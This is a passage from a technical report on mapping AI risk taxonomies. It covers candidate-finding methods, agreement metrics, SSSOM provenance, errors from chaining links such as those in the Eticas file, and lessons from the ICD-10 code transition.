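Medical vocabularies offer good examples of this procedure. In *Expressiveness of an International Semantic Standard for Wound Care*, three nurses were trained in the structure of SNOMED CT, a large vocabulary of clinical terms, and then each mapped a full set of items for documenting leg ulcers. After finding a plausible concept, they had to check the concepts around it in the hierarchy and choose the one that shared the most meaning with the item. The same rule would help with a tiered taxonomy such as AIR 2024, where the first category that looks right may be a level too high. *Mapping the categories of the Swedish primary health care version of ICD-10*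 (Vikström, Skånér and colleagues, 2007) describes how two coders developed rules for mapping 972 diagnosis codes. Written rules keep mappers from answering the same question differently each time it comes up, such as whether a control may link to a harm.

Seeing all the candidates before judging any of them also helps. In *Aligning Biomedical Metadata with Ontologies Using Clustering and Embeddings* (2019), two experts tried to match a data field named "patientnumber". They called the first suggestion, "patient number", identical. When they reached the third, "number of patients", both changed their minds about what the field name meant. A definition or one example value would probably have prevented the confusion.

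### Three ways to find candidates

An expert who knows both taxonomies can match categories that share no words and notice when a category has no counterpart. But reading is slow, and in a list of 314 types the expert may overlook a category in an unexpected place.

A cheaper method uses text embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A program computes one for each category and ranks the possible targets by closeness, usually with cosine similarity:

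cosine similarity of a and b = (a · b) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

Cosine similarity compares two categories using the lists of numbers that represent their text. It is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. The score is the same whichever category comes first, so it can't show which is broader. Two categories about the same topic may score highly even if one is a harm and the other a control.

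The third method is to ask a language model whether two categories mean the same thing, or which of several candidates is the nearest broader one. This method can use whole definitions and identify how two categories are related. Each question takes time and money, so developers often use embeddings to shortlist candidates and ask the model only about those.

AI Atlas Nexus, IBM's library of linked risk taxonomies, offers both automatic methods and labels them experimental. "SEMANTIC" searches an embedding of the available risks, and "INFERENCE" uses a language model to judge whether two risks might be related. This is a weak test, and a correct "yes" would justify only a relatedMatch. In IBM's example, a user proposes links from AILuminate's hazards to the 67 risks in IBM's own atlas. The sample code sets the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, to 0.7, so a second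 run may propose different links.

IBM expects people to check these proposals. The notebook's next step is "essential human verification", and IBM's *Contributing a taxonomy or CoT templates* tells contributors to verify a mapping before adding it to the library. *Risk Atlas Nexus* (Vejsbjerg, Nair and colleagues, 2026) describes the system under its earlier name, with nine taxonomies. It reports over 5,700 visits to the online demonstration and positive informal feedback, but no measurement of how many links are correct. Such measurements have to come from work on other subjects.

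### Scoring links and mappers

Researchers score a mapping against a reference mapping, a set of links they treat as the correct answers. Precision is the share of the mapping's links that are in the reference. Recall is the share of the reference links that the mapping includes. F1 combines precision and recall into a single score.

Suppose there are 100 candidate pairs. The reference links 30 of them, a program links 25, and 20 pairs are in both sets.

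precision = 20 ÷ 25 = 0.80

recall = 20 ÷ 30 = 0.67

F1 = 2 × 0.80 × 0.67 ÷ (0.80 + 0.67) = 0.73

F1 stays close to the lower of the two figures, so a program can't score well by proposing only a few safe links or by proposing every possible link.

When two people map independently, neither is the reference, and researchers measure how far they agree. Suppose the same figures describe two people: one links 30 pairs, the other links 25, and they share 20. Both leave out 65 pairs, so they agree on 85 of the 100. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, since both reject most pairs. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

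kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The agreement expected by chance is 0.30 × 0.25 for linking plus 0.70 × 0.75 for leaving out, for a total of 0.60. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.60) ÷ (1 − 0.60), or about 0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

Kappa depends on which pairs the researchers include. If they add 900 pairs that nobody would link, raw agreement rises to 98.5% and kappa to 0.72, although the two people still disagree about the same 15 pairs. F1 does not change, because it ignores pairs that neither side links.

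### How far experts agree

Experts agree least when they have to find the matching entry themselves in a long list. In *Visibility of Community Nursing Within an Administrative Health Classification System*, two coders mapped 187 nursing concepts to a classification with about 7,000 entries and chose the same match for 47% of the concepts. In *Assessing the Terminological Representation of Context Factors in Clinical Decision-Making*, two reviewers chose the same SNOMED CT concept for 130 of 189 items. They agreed on both the concept and its degree of equivalence for 116 items, or 61% of the total.

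Both pairs settled their remaining differences by discussion. This is normal and sensible, but the resulting agreement is weak evidence for the links, since another pair of experts might have settled on different ones.

Kappa can also be high when people disagree on many of the difficult cases. In *Developing a SNOMED CT–Based Value Set to Document Symptoms and Diagnoses*, two people mapped 827 terms with a kappa of 0.87. A program had already matched 522 of the terms, and both people accepted all of those matches. The 139 terms they disagreed on must therefore be among the other 305, so they disagreed on 46% of the terms that needed human judgment.

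Experts who are given a pair of terms agree fairly well on how the two are related. *Evaluating MedDRA-to-ICD terminology mappings* compares a vocabulary for reporting the side effects of drugs (MedDRA) with the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). Two annotators examined 1,804 pairs that UMLS, a large medical thesaurus, had matched, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.80. They judged only 51% of the pairs to be exact matches, and in 42% the MedDRA term was broader. UMLS also lacked many weaker links. Of 2,400 sampled MedDRA terms with no match in UMLS, 58% had a broader, narrower or partly overlapping counterpart in the ICD.

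Abstract categories are even harder to apply. *Measuring Expert Performance at Manually Classifying Domain Entities under Upper Ontology Classes* (2018) tested experts on the Basic Formal Ontology, a small set of very general categories meant to fit any subject. On average, 51% of their answers matched those of the study's authors. Choosing between "cause", "mechanism" and "harm" in AI taxonomies is a similar but less abstract task.

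According to *Crowdsourcing Ground Truth for Medical Relation Extraction* (2017), Cheatham and Hitzler found that links annotators disagree about are often ambiguous. If a mapper records that two of five reviewers rejected a link, rather than only the final verdict, later users can see that the link may be ambiguous.

### What matching programs get right

The Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative (OAEI) has compared ontology-matching programs on shared test sets since 2004. Abd Nikooie Pour, Blomqvist and colleagues' *Results of the Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative 2025* covers 20 programs and 12 tracks. None of the tracks deals with AI risks, but the results show which kinds of link are easy for programs to find.

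In the anatomy track, programs match about 2,700 categories for the mouse to about 3,300 for humans, and only equalities count. The best program, Matcha, reached an impressive F1 of 0.94, although linking identical names alone gets 0.77. Matcha's recall falls from 0.93 overall to 0.82 on links between categories whose names are not identical. In the track on academic conferences, the best F1 was 0.65, and linking identical names got 0.53. AI risk taxonomies have a less settled vocabulary than anatomy, so the conference figures are probably the better guide.

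Scores on anatomy also benefit from the assumption that each category has at most one match, which does not hold for AI taxonomies. *Open Ontologies* (2026) describes a matching program whose F1 on the same anatomy test rose from 0.18 to 0.83 once it applied this rule. The rule works there because most organs have a single counterpart. If "Violent Crimes" and "Nonviolent Crimes" in one AI taxonomy both fall under "Harmful output" in another, the rule would delete one of two correct links.

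Comparing the output of several programs can identify, with little effort, links that are likely to be right. In *Improving Interoperability among Defence and National Security Ontologies* (2026), researchers checked links between defence vocabularies that at least two programs had proposed. In one task, 94% were correct. They caution that lists made this way are incomplete and that two programs can make the same mistake.

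Complex correspondences, which are links built from several parts, are much harder. Only Matcha entered the conference portion of the OAEI's complex track, and none of its complex links was correct. For the other test sets, the organisers gave partial credit using two measures of how closely a proposed expression resembles the right one. Matcha scored 0.59 on the first measure and 0 on the second for one pair of conference descriptions, so it is unclear how useful its proposals were.

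### Why equivalence scores don't carry over

In 2025 the OAEI added a track called "Beyond Equivalence", in which programs have to find containments and overlaps as well as equalities. The best average F1 was 19% over ten test sets and 9% over the five drawn from industrial product classifications.

The composition of the test sets explains much of this. The reference for one pair of product classifications, GPC and UNSPSC, has 255 equalities, 1,627 containments and 17,738 overlaps. A program that found every equality and proposed nothing else would have perfect precision, but its recall would be

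255 ÷ 19,620 = 1.3%

and its F1 about 2.6%. On an equivalence test the same program would score 100%. The actual programs did worse than this, with a best F1 of 0.56%. The organisers also tried a more lenient score that gives credit when the proposed and correct links cover some of the same subcategories, and the best average was still only 20%.

AI risk mappings may well resemble the product classifications more than anatomy, since Eticas's bias entry had no exact matches at all.

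### Language models as matchers

Lushnei, Shumskyi and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Oracles for Ontology Alignment*, used language models only for difficult cases. LogMap, an established matching program, flagged uncertain links in nine biomedical tasks. A language model then received the names of the two linked concepts, their synonyms and a parent category for each, and judged whether the concepts were the same. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, accepted 82% of the correct links and rejected 73% of the wrong ones. LogMap alone accepted 85% of the correct links but rejected only 24% of the wrong ones. Over all links, average precision rose from 0.81 to 0.85, recall fell slightly, and F1 rose from 0.737 to 0.749. The combined program came second of ten in the OAEI's biomedical track.

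The correct answers to these tests are public, so a model might have memorised them. Lushnei and colleagues checked by asking about identifiers without names, and the answers were no better than chance. The test results were about as good as those with a simulated expert who answers 20% of questions wrongly, but the study did not test human experts.

A reviewer who is wrong 20% of the time can make automatic links worse. Abd Nikooie Pour and colleagues report that ALIN, another matching program, had an F1 of 0.67 on its conference links without a reviewer, 0.79 with a simulated reviewer who made no mistakes, and 0.64 with one who was wrong a fifth of the time. Most of the candidate links were wrong, so the error-prone reviewer accepted many bad ones, and only 36% of its "yes" answers were correct. LogMap asked fewer questions, and its F1 barely changed. IBM is right to advise that people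 verify automatic proposals, but verification by a tired or hurried reviewer may be worse than none.

Results can also vary a lot between tasks. *Agent-OM Results for OAEI 2025*, by Qiang, Wang and Taylor, describes a matcher built on language models that had an F1 of 0.92 on anatomy but 0.21 on two sets of terms for tumours, where LogMap had 0.74.

*AgentMap* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison of equal and broader links. Its program had to find the equal category in the target vocabulary or, if there was none, the nearest broader one. It drew up a shortlist with embeddings, gave the list to GPT-4.1-mini, and moved up the hierarchy if nothing on the list was broad enough. Across four pairs of medical and food vocabularies, it got 75% to 98% of the equal links right and 17% to 51% of the broader ones. When the researchers specified in advance that the answer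 was a broader category, it got 28% to 56% of the broader links right. Two general-purpose embedding models, which ranked categories by similarity alone, put the right broader category first in 0.4% to 26% of cases.

The test scores programs somewhat unfairly. Song and colleagues made the questions about broader links by taking a known equality, deleting the equal category from the target, and accepting only its direct parent as correct. A program that chose the grandparent would get no credit, even though the link would be true and a mapper could use it to recode records, with some loss of detail. The models tested were also well behind the best of late 2026, so current ones may do considerably better. Still, broader links were much harder than equal ones for all five language models.

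Two other studies support this. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) cites work by Macilenti and colleagues, who applied a prompting method that had done well on OAEI tests to a larger, unpublished mapping. The method lost most of its accuracy and failed on broader and narrower links. In *Consistency Is Not Coherence* (2026), a fairly small model answered six of 12 questions about defence vocabularies correctly, and seven after extra training. It tended to be right where the wording matched and wrong where the two standards really differed. Twelve questions are too few to settle much, but the pattern is worrying because people need the most help with links where the wording misleads.

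Labelling how the two terms in an existing link relate seems to be easier. Dymshyts, Ostropolets and Schuemie (2026), in *Large Language Model–Based Classification of ICD-10-CM to SNOMED Mappings*, gave OpenAI's o3 model 715 links from the American version of the ICD to SNOMED CT, all for mental disorders. It labelled 71% as equal, 22% as having a broader target, 6% as having a narrower one and 1% as wrong. A medical professional reviewed the labels, and the researchers corrected 17 where the model had confused harmful drug use, drug abuse and drug use disorder.

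Their definition of "equal" is generous, however. Before comparing the names, a model removes words such as "other" and "unspecified". But "other" usually marks a leftover category for kinds without their own codes. In one of their examples, "Other frontotemporal neurocognitive disorder" becomes equal to "Frontotemporal dementia". In another, the final label is "equal" even though two of three model answers were that the target was broader. Anyone using this method on AI taxonomies would have to keep the word "other".

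### What the SSSOM standard records

Somebody who receives a finished mapping can't tell from the pairs alone whether an expert or an embedding produced them. Matentzoglu, Balhoff and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Standard for Sharing Ontological Mappings (SSSOM)*, designed a table format that keeps this information with each link. IBM uses it for AI Atlas Nexus. The most useful fields for judging a mapping are these:

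| Field | What it holds | What a judge can check |
|---|---|---|
| Relation | A term such as broadMatch | Whether the link could support recoding |
| Justification | The method, from a fixed vocabulary | Whether a person or a program made the link |
| Author and reviewer | Names or personal identifiers | Whether a second person looked at it |
| Date | When somebody made the link | Whether either taxonomy has changed since |
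| Confidence | A number from 0 to 1 | Which links to read again first |
| Comment | Free text | Whether the reason fits the definitions |

SSSOM requires a justification for every link, with separate terms for manual work, for similarity of wording or meaning, and for links that a program derived from other links. *Transparent provenance for derived semantic mappings in SSSOM* proposes another field to list the links from which a derived link came. According to *Combining different points of view on plant descriptions*, the format also lets mappers publish successive versions and give each link its own identifier, so a critic can dispute one link without rejecting the whole table.

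A complete row can still be uninformative. IBM's two sample rows for crimes give "manual mapping curation" as the justification, which identifies the method but does not show that anybody read the definitions. Neither row gives a reason for the mapping, a reviewer or a level of confidence, so anyone judging a real mapping in the same style would have to redo the work.

Confidence needs the most caution, because programs calculate it in different ways. Five of the seven programs in the OAEI's conference track gave every link a confidence of 1.0. In a track on recycling and reuse, all of Matcha's links with the highest confidence were wrong. Its scores still had some value, because every correct link scored above 0.93, and discarding everything below that level cut the number of wrong links from 222 to 44. But nobody could have chosen that cutoff without knowing the correct answers. To find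 out what a confidence of 0.9 means in a particular mapping, a judge has to sample links at that level, read the definitions and count how many of the links are right.

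## Combining links: contradictions and chains

A link can pass every check on its own and still produce a false result when a program combines it with other links. Programs often chain links, using one from A to B and another from B to C to infer one from A to C. They also merge mappings with the taxonomies those mappings connect, and the links may change how categories within a single taxonomy relate to each other.

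### What two links imply

If A, B and C are sets of records and none of them is empty, the main cases are these:

| A to B | B to C | A to C |
|---|---|---|
| equal | any relation | the same relation as B to C |
| inside (broadMatch) | inside (broadMatch) | inside |
| inside (broadMatch) | disjoint | disjoint |
| inside (broadMatch) | contains (narrowMatch) | nothing certain |
| contains (narrowMatch) | inside (broadMatch) | some shared records, otherwise nothing certain |
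| overlap | overlap | nothing certain |
| closeMatch | closeMatch | nothing certain |

The easiest mistake is to go up to a broader category and down again. Suppose, as before, that "Violent Crimes" and "Nonviolent Crimes" both lie inside IBM's "Harmful output". A program can go up from violent crimes to harmful output and then down to nonviolent crimes. Both links are correct, but the two crime categories exclude each other. The same route could also connect two names for one category, so it doesn't show how its two ends are related. *OxO2* (Harmse, Iqbal and colleagues, 2025) describes a mapping service at the European Bioinformatics Institute whose first version could produce such chains, and labels the resulting relation "meaning?".

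That version followed cross-references, which record that two entries are connected but not how. Matentzoglu and colleagues tried it on the term "limb". Following one cross-reference found one suitable match, and following two found seven more that looked suitable, so chaining was clearly useful. But "limb" and "extremities" are related, not equivalent, and a program without that information will treat every entry it reaches through "extremities" as a limb too.

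SKOS supports very few chains. W3C does not let a program infer a broadMatch from an exactMatch followed by a broadMatch, or from two broadMatches in a row, although both inferences hold for sets. Mapping Commons' *Applying Chaining Rules* is more permissive and treats broadMatch and narrowMatch as transitive, so two links of the same kind in a row imply a third of that kind. It describes this as going beyond SKOS, but as a reasonable default that will nearly always hold. The default is safe if mappers use broadMatch only where one category lies inside the other.

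### Why exact matches chain and close matches don't

W3C declares exactMatch transitive but does not declare closeMatch transitive, because it wants to avoid "compound errors". Small differences add up along a chain. Suppose that every category has 100 records and shares 80 of them with the next. The first and third may share as few as 60, the first and fourth as few as 40, and the first and sixth none at all.

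The machine-readable file from Eticas, for example, lists "Security & Misuse" as a close match to two MIT categories, one for malicious actors and one for security vulnerabilities and attacks on AI systems. Both links are reasonable, because the Eticas category covers both misuse and attacks. If closeMatch were transitive, a program would infer that the two MIT categories were close to each other. But they differ, since someone who uses a chatbot to write scam emails is a malicious actor who has not attacked the chatbot.

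An exactMatch can be slightly wrong too, and declaring it transitive doesn't stop small errors from adding up along a chain. Transitivity means that a mapper who writes exactMatch also accepts every exact match that anyone else has attached to either category, including ones added later.

The web has an even stronger link, owl:sameAs, which states that two names refer to the same thing. W3C warns against using it between categories, and gives the example of linking "love" in one vocabulary to "adoration" in another. Each concept would then belong to both vocabularies and have both labels, which breaks the SKOS rule that a concept has only one preferred label in each language. Linking MIT's privacy subdomain to NIST's "Data Privacy" this way would merge them into a single category, and a program could no longer tell which taxonomy had supplied which label.

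### False consequences in the Eticas file

The Eticas file has no date or version number. The notes on the same website are for version 1.4.0, from 2026, and Galdon Clavell and colleagues describe version 3.0.0 in a July 2026 draft, so some of the links below have probably changed.

The file makes Eticas's "Environmental impact" category an exact match to four others: MIT's "Environmental harm", the environmental entries in NIST AI 600-1 and IBM's atlas, and OECD principle 1.1. Because exactMatch is transitive and holds in both directions, these four links imply six more, one for each pair of outside categories. Three of the six look right, and IBM's *AI Atlas Nexus Quickstart* independently lists one of them, an exact match between IBM's environmental risk and NIST's. The other three falsely equate the MIT, NIST and IBM categories with the OECD principle, which the file labels "Inclusive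 growth, sustainable development & environmental sustainability".

This matters for records because the OECD's incident monitor labels its entries by principle. If an automated benefits system deepened poverty, a coder could reasonably choose the principle on inclusive growth, and a program following the links would then file the case under environmental harm. A broadMatch to the OECD principle would have been much better, although a principle and a harm are still different kinds of thing. The program would then derive that environmental harm is narrower than the principle.

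Eticas' *Environmental Impact*, the public page for the category, omits the relations, so this error is not visible there. Galdon Clavell and colleagues still count the principle among the category's strongest anchors, and the link is listed as close or exact in their summary table. If the link is now only close, the false equalities no longer follow.

**Bias.** The two narrowMatches described earlier, which an editor probably wrote the wrong way round, have a false consequence inside Eticas's own taxonomy. They put NIST's area for harmful bias inside Eticas's "Representational harm" and "Dynamic & Systemic bias". Eticas's "Outcome disparities" lies inside that NIST area, so it falls inside both of those categories too. If a bank gave women lower credit limits, that would count as representational harm. The file also equates "Outcome disparities" with MIT's 1.3, unequal performance across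 groups, so 1.3 becomes a kind of representational harm as well.

Reversing the two narrowMatch links would put all three Eticas groups inside the NIST area. The links would then imply nothing about how the groups relate to one another, which is correct.

**Governance.** These links break a rule of SKOS itself. The file marks NIST's area for value chains and component integration as related to "Governance", but also places that area inside "Compliance & process", a subdivision of Governance. W3C does not allow two categories to be related if one is above the other, even indirectly. Reversing the narrowMatch would satisfy the rule, but the mapping would still be wrong, because it would put all of compliance inside a category about suppliers and components.

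The file marks "Transparency & Explainability" as an exact match for both a group of ISO controls on informing people and a category called "TransparencyRisk" in a W3C vocabulary. Together, these links equate the controls with a risk they are supposed to reduce.

A program will also miss some correct consequences, because the file has two identifiers for each of NIST's data privacy, information security and information integrity areas. The program treats the two identifiers as different categories, so it can't combine a link that uses one with a link that uses the other, or detect a conflict between those links.

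### How programs find and repair these faults

Ontology researchers look for such faults by merging both taxonomies with the mapping and using a program called a reasoner to work out what follows. *Logic-based assessment of the compatibility of UMLS ontology sources* (Jiménez-Ruiz, Cuenca Grau and colleagues, 2011) gives two principles that are particularly useful here. Under the conservativity principle, a mapping should not create new relations between categories of the same source. Under the consistency principle, the merged whole should contain no contradiction and every category should still be able to have members. A mapping that leaves some category with no possible members is called incoherent.

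Their examples come from UMLS, the medical thesaurus. It links both "joint" and "set of joints" in one anatomy vocabulary to "joint structure" in SNOMED CT. The two anatomy terms thereby become equal, although their own vocabulary keeps them apart, and this violates conservativity. Incoherence takes a few more steps:

1. In the anatomy vocabulary, every lymphokine is a protein.
2. In the US National Cancer Institute's thesaurus, every therapeutic lymphokine is a pharmacologic substance, and no pharmacologic substance is a protein.
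3. UMLS equates the two protein categories, and it equates lymphokines with therapeutic lymphokines.
4. A lymphokine must therefore be a protein and can't be one, so no lymphokine can exist.

When Jiménez-Ruiz and colleagues joined the two vocabularies through UMLS, the reasoner ran for almost 70 hours and found more than 15,000 categories that could have no members. Experts curate UMLS carefully, so reviewing links one at a time evidently doesn't prevent such contradictions. The number of bad links may be much smaller than 15,000, because if a category can have no members, neither can any category beneath it.

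Testing for every possible change of meaning is harder. According to *A semantic approach to mapping the Provenance Ontology to Basic Formal Ontology* (2024), no program can decide full conservativity in general for the standard web language for ontologies. In practice, researchers check only whether a mapping adds or removes broader and narrower relations within a source.

The weaker check would catch the fault in Eticas's bias links, because outcome disparities gain two new parents. The consistency check would miss it, because Eticas explains only in prose that representational harm excludes unequal allocation, and the file does not declare the two groups disjoint. If it did, the reasoner would infer that no outcome disparity could exist. SKOS has no term for disjoint categories, so consistency checks will miss many contradictions of this sort in risk taxonomies published in SKOS.

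The OECD error would pass both tests, since it equates categories from different taxonomies and leaves the relations within each one unchanged. Adding a correct link could expose it. A mapper could reasonably place MIT's subdomain about inequality inside the OECD principle. Because the error equates that principle with environmental harm, inequality would then lie inside environmental harm, which is a new and plainly wrong relation within MIT's taxonomy.

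One of these checks can be done without a reasoner. If a mapping between two taxonomies contains only equalities, a mapper can sort the rows by target and look for two source categories linked to the same target. Unless the source taxonomy already treats those categories as equal, at least one of the links is suspect.

**Choosing what to remove.** A program that finds a conflict still has to decide which link to change. In the lymphokine case, deleting either link removes the contradiction. A person would keep the link between the protein categories and drop the one that equates all lymphokines with those used as drugs, but logic alone gives no reason to prefer either. *Ontology Alignment Repair through Modularization and Confidence-Based Heuristics* describes a program that turns hierarchies and statements of disjointness into simple rules, looks for combinations that lead to a contradiction,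 and uses confidence scores in its repairs. The search ignores some kinds of statement, so it can miss conflicts. Confidence scores are often unreliable, and the Eticas file has none.

Weakening a link is sometimes better than deleting it. Rovai (2026), in *From Certified Pairs to a Certified Hub*, tested mappings from the Information Exchange Standard (IES), a common vocabulary for exchanging information across the British government, to 13 other vocabularies. For each link, his program translates the broader categories above the source through the mapping and compares them with those above the target. If the target has all the same broader categories and some extra ones, it is probably more specific than the source, and the program changes an exactMatch to a narrowMatch.

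This step removed all 526 conservativity violations in the original mappings, while human review alone left 73. But it removed none of the impossible categories. To remove those, Rovai needed reviewers to reject homonyms (categories with the same name but different meanings). After both steps, 11 of the 12 overlapping pairs of vocabularies passed both tests.

The method would probably help less with AI risks, because many AI risk taxonomies have only two or three levels. Eticas's environmental category has no parent, so Rovai's program would have little or nothing to compare and would leave the OECD link unchanged.

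### Hub taxonomies

Chaining is most useful when many taxonomies need translating into one another. If each of n taxonomies is mapped to a separate hub, n tables are enough, whereas mapping every pair directly would take n(n−1)/2. For the 18 frameworks to which Galdon Clavell and colleagues have mapped their taxonomy, that means 18 tables instead of 153. When one framework changes, its mapper has to revise one table instead of 17.

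Galdon Clavell and colleagues present their taxonomy as a "Rosetta Stone" for this purpose. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is a hub in practice, since most of the crosswalks on NIST's list connect it to another document. But the ISO crosswalks on that list don't state relations, so a user who follows one into the framework and another out of it doesn't learn how the two ISO clauses relate.

A hub loses detail wherever it is coarser than the taxonomies on either side. IBM's "revealing personal information in output" and Eticas's category for leaks of personal data mean nearly the same thing, and a direct mapping can record that. If each instead has only a broadMatch to MIT's broader category 2.1, translation through MIT shows only that both concern privacy. A finer hub would help, but every mapper would have more categories to consider.

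Errors in a hub also spread further. In a hub for 18 frameworks, each table serves 17 translations, so Eticas's OECD link can affect every translation into or out of the OECD principles, though correcting that one row fixes them all. Harmse and colleagues give a deliberately silly example, in which someone mistakenly records "enlarged heart" as an exact match for "enlarged trigeminal ganglion", a nerve cluster in the head. Their program would then derive false links by valid steps. It also stores an explanation for each derived link, so a user can trace the false ones back to the row that caused them.

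Mappings that pass when tested separately can contradict each other when combined. Rovai merged three such mappings between IES and building vocabularies, and five categories in one of the vocabularies, Brick, became impossible, meaning that nothing could belong to them. IES and Brick mean different things by "floor", but the conflict appeared only when a third vocabulary added statements that certain categories can't overlap. Rejecting the one row that matched the two meanings removed the contradiction. The merged mappings then implied 290 links between vocabularies that nobody had written. These links don't contradict anything, but somebody should read a sample of them before relying on them.

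Sometimes the sources themselves conflict. A larger hub that Rovai assembled was inconsistent before he added any mappings because two published standards contradicted each other. *Towards semantic interoperability* reports that combining nine biomedical ontologies from a single collection left 636 of their 207,105 classes with no possible members.

### Accuracy over two and three links

Suppose that 90% of the links in each table are correct, and that a chain is correct only if all its links are. If errors in one table are independent of errors in the next, the share of correct chains is

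0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for two links

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73 for three links

Independence means that knowing the first link is wrong tells you nothing about whether the second is. This is often untrue. A vague category in the hub may cause errors on both sides, so that the same chains fail twice and fewer chains fail in total. For 100 chains, the possible range is wide:

| Links in the chain | Correct if errors never coincide | Correct if errors are independent | Correct if errors always coincide |
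|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 2 | 80 | 81 | 90 |
| 3 | 70 | 73 | 90 |

In *Lost in Translation*, Tordai, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2010) chained pairs of links between large vocabularies in medicine, cultural heritage and libraries, and experts judged how many of the resulting links were correct. The table compares some of their findings with the share that would be correct if errors in the two links were independent.

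| Chain | Accuracy of the two links | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical vocabularies, all links | 0.94 and 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Biomedical vocabularies, links from a name to a synonym | 0.76 and 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| Art thesaurus to Dutch word database to English word database | 0.88 and 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| German to American to French library headings | 0.54 and 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.74 |
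| American to German to French library headings | 0.54 and 0.72 | 0.39 | 0.86 |

Most chains were more accurate than predicted, some by a lot. Tordai and colleagues leave the full explanation to later work, but two reasons seem likely. Many of their links came from matching names, and if three vocabularies all use the same name, both links and the chain tend to be right or wrong together. A chain also forms only where the middle category has a link on each side, which may favour common, well-understood subjects. The 2,334 links between German and American headings and the 2,242 between American and French ones produced only 266 chains. Multiplying the links' accuracies can therefore underestimate the accuracy of the chains that exist, but more is lost in the categories that no chain reaches.

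These results are less reassuring for AI risks than they look. The experts counted close matches as correct, but a close match doesn't justify recoding a record. Accuracy was also lower when the concepts at the two ends of a chain had different names. Of the 50,353 chains in the biomedical data that connected concepts with no name or synonym in common, such as "cranial skeleton" and "skull", 68% were correct. That figure may be the better guide for AI taxonomies, which often use different words for similar risks, such as "hallucination" and "confabulation".

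Tordai and colleagues did not test chains of three links, but these can easily arise when one hub connects to another. IBM's library now includes Eticas's taxonomy alongside IBM's own links to NIST. A program that used the older Eticas links could go from NIST's "Environmental Impacts" to IBM's environmental risk, then to Eticas's category, and then to the OECD principle on inclusive growth. All three links are labelled exact matches and the first two are sound, but the resulting link equates environmental damage with a principle that is largely about economic inclusion. A reviewer who compared the definitions at the two ends would quickly notice the mismatch, so a check of derived links should compare the ends directly, however accurate the tables in between are.

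## What the change of medical codes did to disease trends

On 1 October 2015, hospitals, doctors and insurers in the United States switched from recording diagnoses in ICD-9-CM, an American adaptation of the ninth International Classification of Diseases, to ICD-10-CM, adapted from the tenth. Patients' health presumably did not change overnight, so researchers can compare the billions of diagnoses recorded before and after the switch to see how the new codes affected the count for each disease. AI incident databases have far less data, so medicine probably offers the best evidence on how a change of taxonomy affects numbers.

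Ellis, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *Diagnostic Category Prevalence in 3 Classification Systems*, count 14,567 codes in ICD-9-CM in 2015 and 71,486 in ICD-10-CM in 2017. They cite an earlier estimate that only 5% of the old codes map one-to-one to a new one. Most of the new codes are finer, but some differ in other ways. ICD-9-CM sorts spotting (light bleeding) in pregnancy by whether the patient gave birth during that episode of care, while ICD-10-CM sorts it by trimester, so a code in either system can correspond to several in the other. ICD-10-CM is coarser in a few places, such as primary tuberculosis infection, for which it has one code while ICD-9-CM has seven, depending on whether and how a laboratory confirmed the infection.

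### The General Equivalence Mappings

The federal government published an official mapping between the old and new codes, the General Equivalence Mappings (GEMs). Their user's guide is the National Center for Health Statistics' *Diagnosis Code Set General Equivalence Mappings* (2018). A forward file maps old codes to new ones, and a backward file does the reverse. Each file lists every code in its source taxonomy, but only those target codes that are plausible translations of some source code.

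The backward file is therefore not the forward file reversed. Caskey, Abutahoun and colleagues (2018) report in *Transition to international classification of disease version 10, clinical modification* that the forward file reaches only 24% of the ICD-10-CM codes and the backward file 70% of the ICD-9-CM codes. A researcher who runs an old list of codes for a disease through the forward file may miss many of the new codes for the same disease. To find them, the researcher also has to search the backward file for every new code that maps to a code on the old list.

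Each row gives a source code, a target code and five digits. The first three digits are flags, which are 1 for yes and 0 for no:

| Flag | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate | The two are not equivalent | "Microscopic hematuria", blood in the urine that only a microscope reveals, has three possible new codes |
| No map | The target has no corresponding code | ICD-10-CM has codes for taking too little of an antidepressant, and ICD-9-CM has none |
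| Combination | The source code needs several target codes together | "Severe sepsis with septic shock" becomes "severe sepsis" plus "septic shock" |

The last two digits show which rows of a combination belong together, so a program can tell whether several rows for one code are alternatives, as with the three kinds of hematuria, or apply together, as with sepsis and shock. The plus signs in Eticas's file don't show which is meant.

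The approximate flag is less useful because it is on for most entries and doesn't show whether the target is broader, narrower or merely overlapping. It does help identify some codes that have similar names but different coverage. For example, both taxonomies have a code for yeast infections of "other" urogenital sites, but ICD-10-CM gives some of those sites their own codes, so its "other" covers fewer sites. The GEMs mark that pair as approximate even though the descriptions nearly match.

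These judgments rest on a sensible definition in the US health department's *General Equivalence Mappings Documentation for Technical Users*, where the "complete meaning" of a code is everything that a coder would correctly classify under it, given its title, the notes and the index. This is close to treating a category as the set of records that belong in it.

The GEMs list the reasonable matches for each code, and users have to choose among them for their own purpose. In its guide, the National Center for Health Statistics writes that "GEMs are not crosswalks," using "crosswalk" to mean a table with a single match for each code. For a small number of records, the centre advises going back to the original medical record and coding it again, which it considers quicker and more accurate. Someone who has only the old codes can't recover the missing detail and has to adopt a rule, such as always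 choosing the most common option, and write it down.

CMS, the agency that runs the large public insurance programmes, produced one-to-one tables, using hospital data on how common each code was to help choose between possible matches. It made them for insurers whose computers could not yet handle the new codes. CMS converted its own systems to accept the new codes directly and did not use the tables.

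### How many of the mappings were tangled

*A narrative review of the impact of the transition to ICD-10* (Kusnoor, Blasingame and colleagues, 2019) describes a study by Boyd and colleagues of 24,008 billing diagnoses from Illinois Medicaid, the state's insurance programme for people on low incomes. Boyd's team judged 36% of the mappings from ICD-9-CM to ICD-10-CM to be "convoluted".

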